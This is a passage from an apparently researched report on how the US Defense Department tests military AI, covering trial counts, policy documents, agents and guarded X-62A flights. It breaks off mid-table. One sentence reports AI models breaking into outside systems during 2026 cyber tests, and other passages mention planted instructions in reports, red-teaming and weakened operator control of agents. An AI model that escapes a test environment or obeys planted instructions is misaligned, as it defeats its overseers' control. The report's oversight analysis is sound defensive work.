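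The last column cautiously assumes that results for the old model no longer count after an update. Under that assumption, an air force that retrained the finder every month would need 14,352 clean passes a year to keep showing 99% in four terrains.

A rule of no failures can also reject good systems. A finder that is 99.9% reliable has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 299 passes, and so failing a test for 99% reliability. The air force could allow one mistake, but it would then need 473 passes and would have to choose that rule in advance. If testers added passes after each failure until the result looked acceptable, they would overstate their confidence.

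All these figures assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Video can easily break the first assumption, because 299 frames at 30 frames a second are only ten seconds of footage, probably of a single ambulance. Separate passes are better, but passes on the same sortie share the weather, the light and perhaps the ambulance. If the air force flew its 299 passes on 13 sorties, and results within a sortie were nearly always the same, it would have little more than 13 independent trials, enough to support a claim of about 79%. The second assumption fails if, for instance, the ambulances in the trials carry large red crosses and the ones in the war zone are muddy vans.

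Testers are unlikely to fly 11,980 passes over ambulances, but a computer can score that many clips. Large numbers therefore have to come from model tests and simulation, while a much smaller number of live trials checks whether the clips resemble reality. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Its reasons include models' sensitivity to small changes in input and their number of parameters, which can reach hundreds of millions in computer vision.

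One of the guidebook's remedies is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to supplement physical tests. An engineer might prove that no change in brightness below a certain size can alter the label on a given image. The proof covers every such change without sampling, but it does not cover other changes, such as those caused by mud. The guidebook also recommends involving testers early, to check that a viable test programme could support each requirement. A tester who saw "99.9% in all four terrains" in a draft could point out, before anyone signed a contract, that verifying it would take 11,980 trials.

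### Which documents bind a programme

According to GAO, test policies require courses of action, while guidance is generally optional. Instruction 5000.89 is policy, and from 2020 it covered all testing. In December 2024, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) took over the parts on operational tests and on live-fire tests, which measure a system's lethality and ability to survive attack. The manual on AI discussed earlier took effect the same day and applies the new instruction to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

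| Document | Date | Force | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.89 | November 2020 | Binding | Developmental tests |
| CDAO frameworks | May 2024 | Guidance | The four kinds of AI testing |
| Instruction 5000.98 | December 2024 | Binding | Operational and live-fire tests |
| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Binding | Operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems |
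| Developmental-test guidebook | February 2025 | Guidance | Developmental tests of AI |

Instruction 5000.98 requires testers to evaluate a version of the system that represents what forces will field, with trained operators and, where relevant, the staff who defend it against cyberattack. Test conditions must include the environmental extremes relevant to operations and the threats the programme expects over the system's life. The instruction sets no number of trials. Planners determine a "defensible" scope of testing by assessing the risks.

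The instruction also encourages testers to combine evidence from different phases, using Bayesian and similar methods. Testers estimate a system's reliability from earlier tests and revise the estimate as new results arrive, so they may need fewer new trials. How many fewer depends on whether the earlier results still apply, so test agencies must set criteria for accepting data from earlier, combined tests and review whether later hardware or software changes have affected data they had already accepted. For a retrained vehicle finder, testers would use that review to decide whether the air force can reuse any of its 1,196 passes or must start again.

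The binding rules treat the four kinds of testing unequally. Under the Department of Defense's manual, test agencies must collect data on how people and the machine work together, and operational testing must include tests of the model inside the system. Operational testing "may include" tests of the model as a standalone component. These priorities make sense for judging whether a unit can do its job. But standalone tests are the only affordable way to run thousands of trials, so a programme that skipped them could comply with this part of the manual and still know little about rare errors.

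Each service's operational test agency runs the tests, and the Pentagon's independent test office monitors tests of systems on its oversight list. Under instruction 5000.98, a bad report does not automatically stop a programme. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, for example, considers the test reports when deciding whether a programme may proceed. Only the statute on major weapon programmes, described earlier, requires a programme to complete operational tests before full production.

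Most of this detailed guidance does not cover generative AI. The manual excludes it, and the guidebook leaves the issues raised by generative AI to future releases. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no newer edition of the guidebook. Instruction 5000.98 still applies to a system that contains a commercial language model, but its general rules on realistic conditions and trained operators offer little help in deciding, for example, whether a summary of an intelligence report is good enough.

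### A targeting tool goes through the software pathway

A programme office has to turn all these documents into plans. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the documents support that work on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software in short, repeated cycles. They traced two invented programmes through the pathway's planning phase. One was an AI tool that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, running on hardware near the front with unreliable connections. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. It served as a control, to show whether any vagueness in the documents was specific to AI or a weakness of the pathway generally.

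For each programme, the study rated policy in five areas (data, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep, and human oversight) as explicit, partial or absent. "Explicit" meant that a document gave a direct mandate, a role, a decision trigger or specific required content. "Partial" meant that relevant policy existed but was too general for offices to apply consistently.

For the targeting tool, only testing was rated "explicit", and the other four areas were rated partial. Traceability, for example, was partial because no document clearly required a record linking each release to its data, training settings and model weights. Without one, the office might not be able to tell whether a bad recommendation came from poisoned data or a software exploit.

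Even the rating for testing depended on optional documents. The core instructions require a test strategy and encourage automated, repeated tests, but Lugo and Davis found them less specific about what performance is acceptable when outputs vary. The CDAO guidance supplied that detail.

Suppose testers run 20 slightly different versions of one scene through the targeting tool, and it ranks the right vehicle first in 17 of them. An ordinary software test has one input and one expected answer, so the result would depend on which version the tester picked. A usable criterion has to state what share of answers must be right, with what confidence and under which conditions. Lugo and Davis warn that offices unaware of the CDAO guidance may use ordinary software tests. They recommend an AI branch of the pathway and more specific content in its standard planning documents.

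The study has two weaknesses. One author, who had worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, and the paper describes them as structured judgements that another coder might not reproduce. More seriously, its list of documents, compiled in November 2025, leaves out instruction 5000.98 and the manual on AI, although both had been in force for almost a year. Including them would have made the binding rules look stronger, because the manual requires independent test data and has testers allow for chance variation between training runs. The gap would probably have narrowed but not closed, because the manual leaves the required performance metrics to each programme's requirements process. An office would still have to decide for itself whether 17 out of 20 is enough.

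### GAO's review of weapon testing

GAO-26-107009, a December 2025 GAO audit of weapon-testing policy in general, compared the Pentagon's rules with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product), and getting regular feedback from users. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected these practices best. The policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, largely did not reflect them. Those two categories together account for most spending on weapons. GAO also found no evidence that the programmes it examined had applied the practices in their acquisition and test strategies.

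All four practices suit AI especially well. A model that changes every month needs repeated tests, and a tester who joins after the contract is signed may find that the government has no right to the data. Yet instruction 5000.89 lets testers help shape the acquisition strategy only on the software and middle-tier routes. Instruction 5000.98 extends this to all routes, but neither instruction gives testers access to the contractor's digital twins.

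A test official had set out the idea of testing as a continuum in a 2023 white paper, but GAO found it neither in policy nor in practice across the department. The office responsible was revising its developmental-test policy at the time.

The audit made 13 recommendations, mostly to write the four practices into policy. The Pentagon agreed with seven, agreed in part with five and rejected one.

### The cut to the operational-test office

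While GAO was working on its audit, the Pentagon reduced the office that oversees operational tests. The secretary of defense's May 2025 memorandum cut the office's civilian and military staff from about 94 to about 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The stated reason was that the office duplicated other work. Each service already has its own test agency, and the independent office exists to check those agencies' work. A second memorandum, in November 2025, directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements as part of a plan to field urgently needed weapons faster.

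The Pentagon has reason to want faster delivery. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about ten years for a similar group in 2019. Testers contribute to some delays. Air Force officials told GAO that test teams had historically not shared their findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers learned of faults late.

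But GAO traces most of the problems that appear in testing to earlier decisions, above all to optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform, and calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". If that is right, less oversight will get a weapon to forces earlier without making it work any sooner. GAO did not assess whether the changes ordered in November would solve the problems it had found, because the memorandum ordering them came out months after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon.

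The independent test office wrote both instruction 5000.98 and the manual on AI less than six months before it was ordered to shrink. According to the manual, an update will cover generative AI and reinforcement learning once test procedures for them mature, but the office would have to write it with far fewer people. Until it does, the manual has no binding test rules designed for programmes that use those kinds of AI, and CDAO's advice remains optional.

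## General-purpose models and agents on military networks

The Pentagon's detailed test rules for AI do not cover generative AI, yet the department wants to make it available to all three million of its civilian and military staff. It is doing so mainly with general-purpose models, which are usually commercial and have no single military function. A headquarters might use the same model to summarise intelligence reports and draft supply requests. The Pentagon is also developing agents, which are models that plan and act in steps, for instance by searching a database, running a calculation and passing the result to another program.

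In January 2026 the secretary of defense told the department to make new models available within weeks of their release. In June the president ordered it to make sure its AI is reliable and controllable. Congress had already required the department to assess its major AI systems, but gave it until the start of 2028 to do so.

### The 30-day target and the waiver board

The January order is in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), in which Secretary Pete Hegseth directed CDAO to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables" the department to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The order concerns supply and does not require any unit to switch models by day 30, but it leaves little time for testing. Suppliers could give testers more time by sharing models before release, but the memo does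 not require them to.

Hegseth also wanted a "wartime approach to blockers". The memo lists areas in which the department must eliminate blockers, including test and evaluation and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that a system needs before it runs on a military network. He might have meant removing whatever holds up tests, since the list also includes data sharing and hiring, which he wants more of. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts test rules among the obstacles.

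The under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The instruction on operational tests, the manual on AI and the directive on autonomous weapons are all internal rules, so on a literal reading the board could set any of them aside. It could not waive section 4171, the statute on operational tests for major weapon programmes. The memo doesn't settle whose power prevails when an internal rule names its own gatekeeper, as the manual does with the head of the independent test office and the directive with the deputy secretary, although the secretary outranks both officials.

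The memo sets no criteria or time limit for a waiver and does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public. If the board waived the directive on autonomous weapons, the notice requirement in section 1061 would presumably still apply. The memo also puts the under secretary who oversees policy on developmental testing in charge of the board that can waive it, and these two roles may conflict.

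CDAO is in a similar position, because it wrote the Pentagon's test frameworks for AI and must now also measure "deployment velocity" for the department's main AI projects and report on it every month. Hegseth wants funding decisions to rest mainly on how much people use AI systems and how they affect missions. A summarising tool that leaves out an important warning in one report out of fifty could score very well on use. The fault would show up in the measure of mission impact only if somebody traced a bad decision back to the missing warning.

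### The assurance pillar of NSPM-11

The June memorandum that ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons also covers AI in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must apply "rigorous" measures that include testing, evaluation, validation and verification. (The same pillar calls for contract terms that stop a supplier from disabling a system that forces depend on.)

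The memorandum defines all four qualities. Suppose a headquarters uses a commercial model to summarise intelligence reports for its planners.

- Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A tester could count how many of 1,000 typical reports the model summarises without a serious error.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The tester could repeat the count with badly translated reports, or with reports in which an enemy has planted instructions to the model.
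- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Engineers might try to make the model flag gaps in a report and stop guessing what belongs there.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Staff would need to see what the model produced, stop it and return to the previous version.

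The definition of robustness is demanding because most tests show how a system performs inside its operating envelope. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because staff can ask for almost anything and nobody has defined the envelope. Steerability is even harder to verify. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that even developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of the most advanced models, so evaluators mostly observe how a model responds to selected inputs. A tester can show that the summariser flagged the gaps in 500 reports, but not that engineers have changed what causes it to guess.

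The memorandum sets no pass marks. It leaves the detail to standard test methods, which the secretary of defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence had to submit within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods, and the agencies may classify them. Outsiders therefore may not know whether the methods were delivered, and it is unclear whether testers have them. The memorandum gives the NSA a named role in producing the methods but gives none to CDAO or the independent test office, although those two offices wrote the existing guidance on AI tests.

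NSPM-11 does not contain the 30-day rule that some commentators attribute to it. It directs agencies to revise their buying processes so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. Its only 30-day limit applies to reports on waivers that let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop.

A board that the secretary created presumably cannot waive a presidential order. But the order does not specify how much testing is enough, so the board could waive a particular test rule and the department could still say it had complied. The memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights, so nobody outside the government can use it to challenge this in court.

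### The evaluation harness

Testers can keep to a 30-day schedule only if much of their work is automated and prepared in advance. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for the means to do this, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*. Their project, MYSTIC DEPOT, sought an evaluation harness, which is software that gives different models the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the results. The agencies wanted it to assess any supplier's system on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

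| Function the agencies asked for | What it could do for the summariser |
|---|---|
| Model interface | Connect the old and new models in the same way, so that neither gets an easier test |
| Execution engine | Run both models on the same set of reports |
| Measurement and scoring | Check each summary for facts that experts marked as essential |
| Output and reporting | Break down the errors by type of report for the officer who decides whether to switch |
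| Continuous monitoring and analytics | Take in each new model automatically, repeat the tests and show changes over time |
| Simulation of poor networks | Cut the bandwidth or drop the connection halfway through a report |
| Automated red-teaming | Attack the model, for instance with instructions hidden in a report |
| Interfaces for expert review | Compare workload, usability and results for analysts alone, the model alone and both together |

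The agencies also wanted benchmarks (sets of tasks with scoring rules) for government work at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels. Companies had to explain how they would find out what users need, break the work into tasks, write the inputs and scoring criteria, set a baseline, and validate and maintain the benchmark. They also had to address "gaming resistance", so that suppliers could not train models on the answers.

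Suppose the summariser gets 97% of reports right, and the headquarters wants to know whether a new model has slipped to 95%. For a test at the usual 95% confidence level with an 80% chance of noticing such a drop, each model needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 reports.

The harness would already hold the old model's results, so experts would have only the new model's 1,500 summaries to check. At ten minutes per summary, that is 250 hours of work, or 25 hours for each of ten experts. They could finish comfortably within 30 days, but probably not if they first had to collect the reports and agree on what counts as an error.

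The same test is much worse at detecting rare errors. Even if none of the 1,500 summaries contained an invented enemy position, testers could rule out only a rate above about one in 500. A department that summarised 100,000 reports a month might still get about 200 summaries with invented positions.

Companies had until 24 March to respond. Neither agency appears to have announced an award since.

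### Section 1533 and the calendar

Congress had already ordered its own assessment in Section 1533 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The section requires the secretary of defense to set up a team, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must contain performance standards, test procedures, documentation and security requirements, and a check on compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

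A system is major if it meets three conditions. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support either military activities or the department's other functions, such as personnel management, a condition that almost every system meets. Systems that the department uses only for research or testing do not count.

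The threshold of 500 users is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. A writing assistant with 20,000 users might need an assessment, while a tool that recommends targets to 60 planners would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that only a few people may have access to some of the most powerful systems, in highly consequential uses. Whether a tool meets the threshold also depends on what counts as one system. If the 60 planners reach their tool through a platform that serves the whole department, the statute doesn't settle whether the Pentagon should count all the platform's users or only the planners.

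Section 1533 also sets no minimum score for systems. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, because a number in a statute would soon be out of date, but they wanted more guidance on undefined terms such as "governance structures". More seriously, section 1533 has no equivalent of section 4171's block on production, so the Pentagon may use a system before it is assessed or after a bad assessment.

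The deadlines are also far apart. Suppose a supplier releases a model on 1 January 2027 and the Pentagon meets the 30-day target.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The supplier releases the model |
| 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon has the model in use |
| 1 June 2027 | CDAO's team must complete the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | The Pentagon must complete its first assessments |

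Staff could use the model for four months before the framework exists and for eleven months before the assessment of the system containing it is due. If the supplier released a successor every three months, staff would be using their fourth model by then, and an assessment begun in the summer might describe a model no longer in use. The framework must include time periods for validating models, so CDAO's team could make an assessment expire when the model changes, but the statute does not require this.

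The team may finish early, and the Pentagon's general instruction on operational tests still applies in the meantime. But because that instruction is an internal rule, the Barrier Removal Board can waive it, though not the final assessment.

Basumallik and colleagues also question how these efforts fit together. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise how it buys advanced models, while the team under section 1533 is to write guidelines for evaluating future models on a much slower schedule. Congress will at least get a briefing within 30 days of each milestone in section 1533.

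### Why agents are harder to test

A summariser turns a report into a summary, which a test harness can score. Agents do much more between the input and the result. The January memo made agents for battle management a priority, with uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). The Pentagon launched this project, Agent Network, in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current test methods could justify in such systems when used for military command and control.

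Researchers screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test, identified eight, and compared these with seven properties of agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to delegate. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

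In one of the paper's scenarios, a planning agent receives a campaign objective and proposes courses of action over a long planning cycle. It retains information from earlier sessions, changes its priorities as the situation develops, and delegates parts of the job to subagents that model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection.

Three of the assumptions are that testers can bound the system's behaviour, specify its inputs and list the other systems it connects to, all in advance. Testers have to divide up the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though they don't need to foresee every action. The planning agent chooses which sources to query, and it may gain new tools after certification. If it was tested with six databases and now consults nine, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave.

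Another three are about stability: that the system behaves similarly when testers repeat a trial, that old evidence stays valid, and that the system's objectives stay the same. Suppose the agent takes 50 steps to produce a plan and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps were independent, it would get through all 50 without a mistake in only

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

of runs. They are not independent, because each output becomes the input to the next step, so testers cannot work out the reliability of a whole run from the reliability of single steps. They have to test whole runs. Memory makes this worse. The 299 clean trials that would show 99% reliability for a fresh agent are weak evidence about the same agent after a month of planning sessions. Testers could repeat the trials from saved copies of its memory at several ages, but a new tool might oblige them to begin again.

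The seventh assumption is that evidence about the parts still holds once engineers combine them. The strike subagent might produce a sound plan that uses fuel the supply subagent has just as reasonably assigned to another unit. Testing either subagent alone would not reveal the conflict.

The last is that a human operator can control the system. When an agent works fast, delegates and changes over time, the operator knows less about what it is doing and has less time to step in. The presence of an operator therefore does not prove that anyone is overseeing the agent.

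Richard and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of an assurance case for an agent is the argument connecting the evidence to the claims. A programme can have a clear claim ("the agent produces sound plans") and plenty of evidence (hundreds of good runs), but still lack a good reason to think that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one. An official who checks only that the reports exist would not notice this gap.

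They propose making narrower claims, which they think testers could support once the methods mature. They derive ten, covering every group of assumptions except human control. For the planning agent, a bounded mission envelope might be supply planning in one theatre, with six named databases and sessions of no more than three days. Testers would judge the agent's whole path to a plan, including what it looked up and delegated, because a bad process can produce a sound plan by luck. Software would enforce limits while the agent runs, for example by blocking any attempt to send an order. Testers would also start the agent many times from the same situation and report how much the plans vary.

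Some evidence can come only from use, so the paper recommends that forces field agents in stages, monitor their behaviour, remeasure them periodically and watch for shifts in their goals. Where nobody can produce the evidence, a named person should be responsible for the remaining risk, and the approval should lapse under set conditions so that officials have to decide again whether to field the agent. The planning agent's approval, for example, might end after 60 days or as soon as somebody connects a seventh database.

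Richard and colleagues argue from documents and ran no tests on agents. Most of the literature they used predates military agents, they saw no classified work, and they chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Some programmes may already do part of what they recommend. They also didn't assess methods for showing that operators can supervise an agent, though supervision is the safeguard officials most often promise. Their central point holds despite these limits, because it follows from how agents with memory and changing tools work.

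### Speed or testing first

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. While a department waits, its staff carry on using the old model or none. If the old summariser makes a serious error in 5% of reports and the new one in 3%, a department that summarises 100,000 reports a month gets 2,000 more summaries with serious errors each month it waits. Waiting from the end of January to June for the assessment framework would add about 8,000. An enemy that adopts new models faster would gain in the meantime. Field use also reveals faults that testers miss, and Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years". The finding that some evidence about agents can come only from use gives this argument some support.

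The case for testing first starts with the 5% and 3% figures. Nobody knows that the new model is better until somebody measures it, and an average can hide new errors that are rarer but worse. User feedback works when users can see the fault. A planner will notice if the summariser crashes, but not if it omits a warning the planner never knew about. When the whole department uses one model, everyone also has the same blind spot, and an enemy who discovers it can wait for a crisis to exploit it. The Pentagon can't rely entirely on suppliers' tests either. Richard and colleagues point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's July 2026 disclosures of failures in their evaluation programmes.

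The two sides differ most over errors that users cannot see or undo. If a model drafts a clumsy email, the sender can fix it, and a delay of several months to prevent that would be absurd. If a model recommends the wrong target, the person who approves the strike may have no independent way to notice. Rapid deployment is therefore a reasonable default for drafting emails but a bad one for recommending targets. The January memo doesn't make this distinction and calls for the latest models "across all echelons". Congress was more careful in section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, on the security of AI systems, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing the risks when it imposes security requirements on contractors. Given the memo, Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Pentagon will weigh them evenly.

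### The House's rapid-deployment framework

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026, would have CDAO create a rapid deployment framework, with the goal of making AI systems available within 30 days of public release. The framework would cover only "enterprise AI platforms", meaning centrally managed platforms that serve several parts of the department. It would exclude tools for a single programme or mission, such as target recommendation. This would not entirely keep rapidly deployed models out of targeting, because a planner could still ask a model on a general platform which building to strike.

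The framework would include security tests with simulated attacks, faster authorisations to operate, and a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status. An investigator could use the registry to find out which model the headquarters was using when a bad summary went out. The framework would also have to comply with all "applicable" test requirements in law, policy and guidance, but a requirement that the Barrier Removal Board has waived may no longer be applicable. The annual reports to Congress would track progress towards the 30-day objective. The section's required metrics measure time, and CDAO would not have to report how often the models it deployed were worse than the ones they replaced.

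Section 1501 of the same text would partly fill that gap by creating a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme would cover events that caused harm or could foreseeably have caused it, and would protect people who report them in good faith. For some events, the Pentagon would have to confirm that a fix was in place before continuing to use the system. Such reporting would make fast deployment easier to defend, because faults would reach somebody who has to act on them.

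Neither section was law as of 8 December 2026. In October, senators from both parties introduced a separate bill on commercial models already in use. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the bill would direct the secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

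## Sandboxes: isolated computing environments and guarded flight tests

If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, it will have new models in use long before it has assessed them. A sandbox lets staff try a model in the meantime without putting operations at risk. For most software, engineers can isolate the sandbox from operational systems, but AI that flies aircraft must eventually fly a real one. The US Air Force therefore lets AI control modified fighter jets within enforced limits, with a pilot aboard who can take over.

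### Section 1534 and its task force

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) provides for AI sandboxes and defines one as a "secure, isolated computing environment" for experimentation, training, testing and development "without affecting operational systems". A sandbox must be usable without specialised technical knowledge and designed for everyone from novices to experts.

The law therefore treats a sandbox as a place to train staff as well as test models. A supply officer who has never used a language model could ask one to summarise last year's fuel reports, then compare the summary with the originals. If the model invents a delivery, the officer learns to check its work without disrupting real fuel supplies. Basumallik and colleagues commend Congress for giving staff training at least as much attention as developing and testing models, which is usually the main purpose of a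 sandbox. The emphasis makes sense because people who rely too heavily on a good tool can do worse than people without it.

But practising with a tool does not test it. If 500 officers try the summariser and like it, the Pentagon still does not know how often it leaves out a warning. Section 1534 includes evaluation among the purposes of a sandbox but does not require any particular evaluation.

The section gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up a task force, chaired by the head of CDAO, to coordinate sandboxes across the department. Its members are mostly chief information officers, AI officers and communications directors. The membership list includes no test organisation, though the chair may add other officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the task as creating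 standard requirements for sandboxes. The requirements listed in the section cover user interfaces, computing power, ready-made models and data, and teaching materials, but do not mention test evidence or the strength of the isolation.

The task force had to brief the defence committees on its goals by 1 August, and it will dissolve at the start of 2030. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of the briefing or of the task force's creation. The section does not require an announcement, so both may have happened without one. In May, CDAO announced a GenAI.mil Task Force, a 180-day pilot that places AI experts in operational units (Collins, 2026). That seems to be a separate body, and its job is to bring generative AI into military work faster.

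### No rule for leaving the sandbox

Section 1534 requires sandboxes to support both the development and the deployment of models, but it has no rule for when a model is ready to leave the sandbox. Basumallik and colleagues want the task force to plan how to judge this and how to move successful experiments into the rest of the department. They worry mainly that good tools will remain in sandboxes too long. A clear rule would help with that and would also give officials grounds for keeping a bad tool in the sandbox.

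At present the main hurdle is probably the authorisation to operate, a security check in which a senior official accepts the risks of running a system with an agreed set of security controls. An official reviewing the summariser would ask who can log in and where the data go, but might never ask how many warnings it omits.

In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) reports that these approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army's approval for its main network does not cover devices in the field, which need a separate assessment. Section 1534 directs the task force to streamline approvals where it can. Streamlining would speed up the security check but would not add a check on performance.

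The services do not share a standard for performance evidence either. According to Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, each service's test authority sets its own rules for sample size and statistical methods. If the Air Force had certified an AI tool that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would have no obligation even to read the Air Force's evidence. Courtney recommends a tiered certification pathway, among other changes.

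Congress had some reason not to write an exit rule itself, since no single test could suit both a tool that formats memos and one that ranks targets. The Pentagon's general test rules still apply outside the sandbox, but they are largely written for programmes with a manager and a test plan, and a tool that a captain builds in a sandbox may have neither. Congress could have told the task force to write exit criteria that vary by use. For the summariser, these might set a maximum rate of serious errors on recent reports and require the tool to return to the sandbox whenever the supplier changes the model.

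### Testing the isolation

Isolation can fail too. In 2026, AI models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because setup errors had connected the test environments to the internet.

Testers should therefore verify that the environment is isolated. Before anyone loads the model, an engineer could place a harmless decoy server outside the boundary and try to reach it from inside by every route they can think of. Reaching the server would show that the environment is not isolated, but failing to reach it is weaker evidence, because a capable model may find a route the engineer missed. Somebody should therefore also watch for outgoing traffic during the test. The engineer would need to repeat the check after each change to the network settings. Section 1534 does not require any of this, though the security approval might cover some of it.

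### Policy sandboxes

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), CDAO's policy staff use "sandbox" differently, to mean an interagency effort to compare uses of AI with existing Pentagon policy and find gaps, risks, and problems with safety or performance. This does not require anyone to run a model. If staff examined the vehicle finder this way, they might notice that the directive on autonomous weapons probably does not cover it when it runs on an unarmed drone.

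That would be worth knowing, especially as the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. But a finding about the rules would be no evidence that the finder can recognise a vehicle. An official who hears that a system has been through a sandbox should therefore ask which kind of sandbox it was.

### AI at the controls of the X-62A

The Air Force's best-known aircraft for testing AI is the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that AI can fly and that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers train AI agents in simulation before the agents control the jet. They also test the aircraft and its new equipment on the ground, which took up to three months for the most recent flights.

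*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for flying a neural-network controller close to another aircraft, shows how a guarded flight test can work. Engineers first simulate every flight scenario. A human pilot flies the aircraft to the test range before the test begins and stays aboard throughout. The limits on the controller leave a buffer, so the safety pilot still has room to recover if the controller breaks one. The pilot also takes over if any other aircraft comes too close.

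The first AI flights took place in December 2022, with agents that came partly from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) notes that the programme's agents had gone from simulated dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December. Some agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and others dogfought against simulated AI opponents. The jet had to stay within real airspace boundaries, but it could not collide with a simulated opponent.

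According to AFRL, the guarded approach also let engineers swap one agent for another in minutes, and update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. An official attributed this speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which ends the AI's control when the flight reaches a preset limit. Because this system is separate from the agent, engineers don't have to prove that each new version is safe by itself before it flies.

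DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month the X-62A flew against a live opponent. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, called the September encounters the first dogfights within visual range between an AI and a human. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

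That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights tested a changing system rather than one fixed version. Testers can learn little about the final version from the fifth flight, whether it went well or exposed a fault that the team then fixed. The flights showed that AI could control a fighter safely under supervision, but gave much weaker evidence about how reliable any one agent was.

### How software takes control back

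A safety trip stops the experiment abruptly. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler method on the X-62A. As the aircraft nears a limit, software gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre.

The safe manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Suppose the limit is a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. The software keeps simulating what would happen if the aircraft began the turn now, and measures how close it would come to the line. It has to look ahead because fast aircraft need a lot of room. The radius of a level turn is

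R = V² / (g tan φ),

where V is the speed, φ the bank angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so software that waited until the aircraft was 1 km from the line would be too late.

Call the smallest margin in the simulated turn h. The software gives the safe turn a weight of

λ = e^(−βh),

and gives the pilot's command the remaining 1 − λ. The constant β sets how early the software starts to intervene. If the software measures h in seconds and β is 0.5, the weights are as follows.

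| Margin left if the turn begins now | Weight of the pilot's command | Weight of the safe turn |
|---|---|---|
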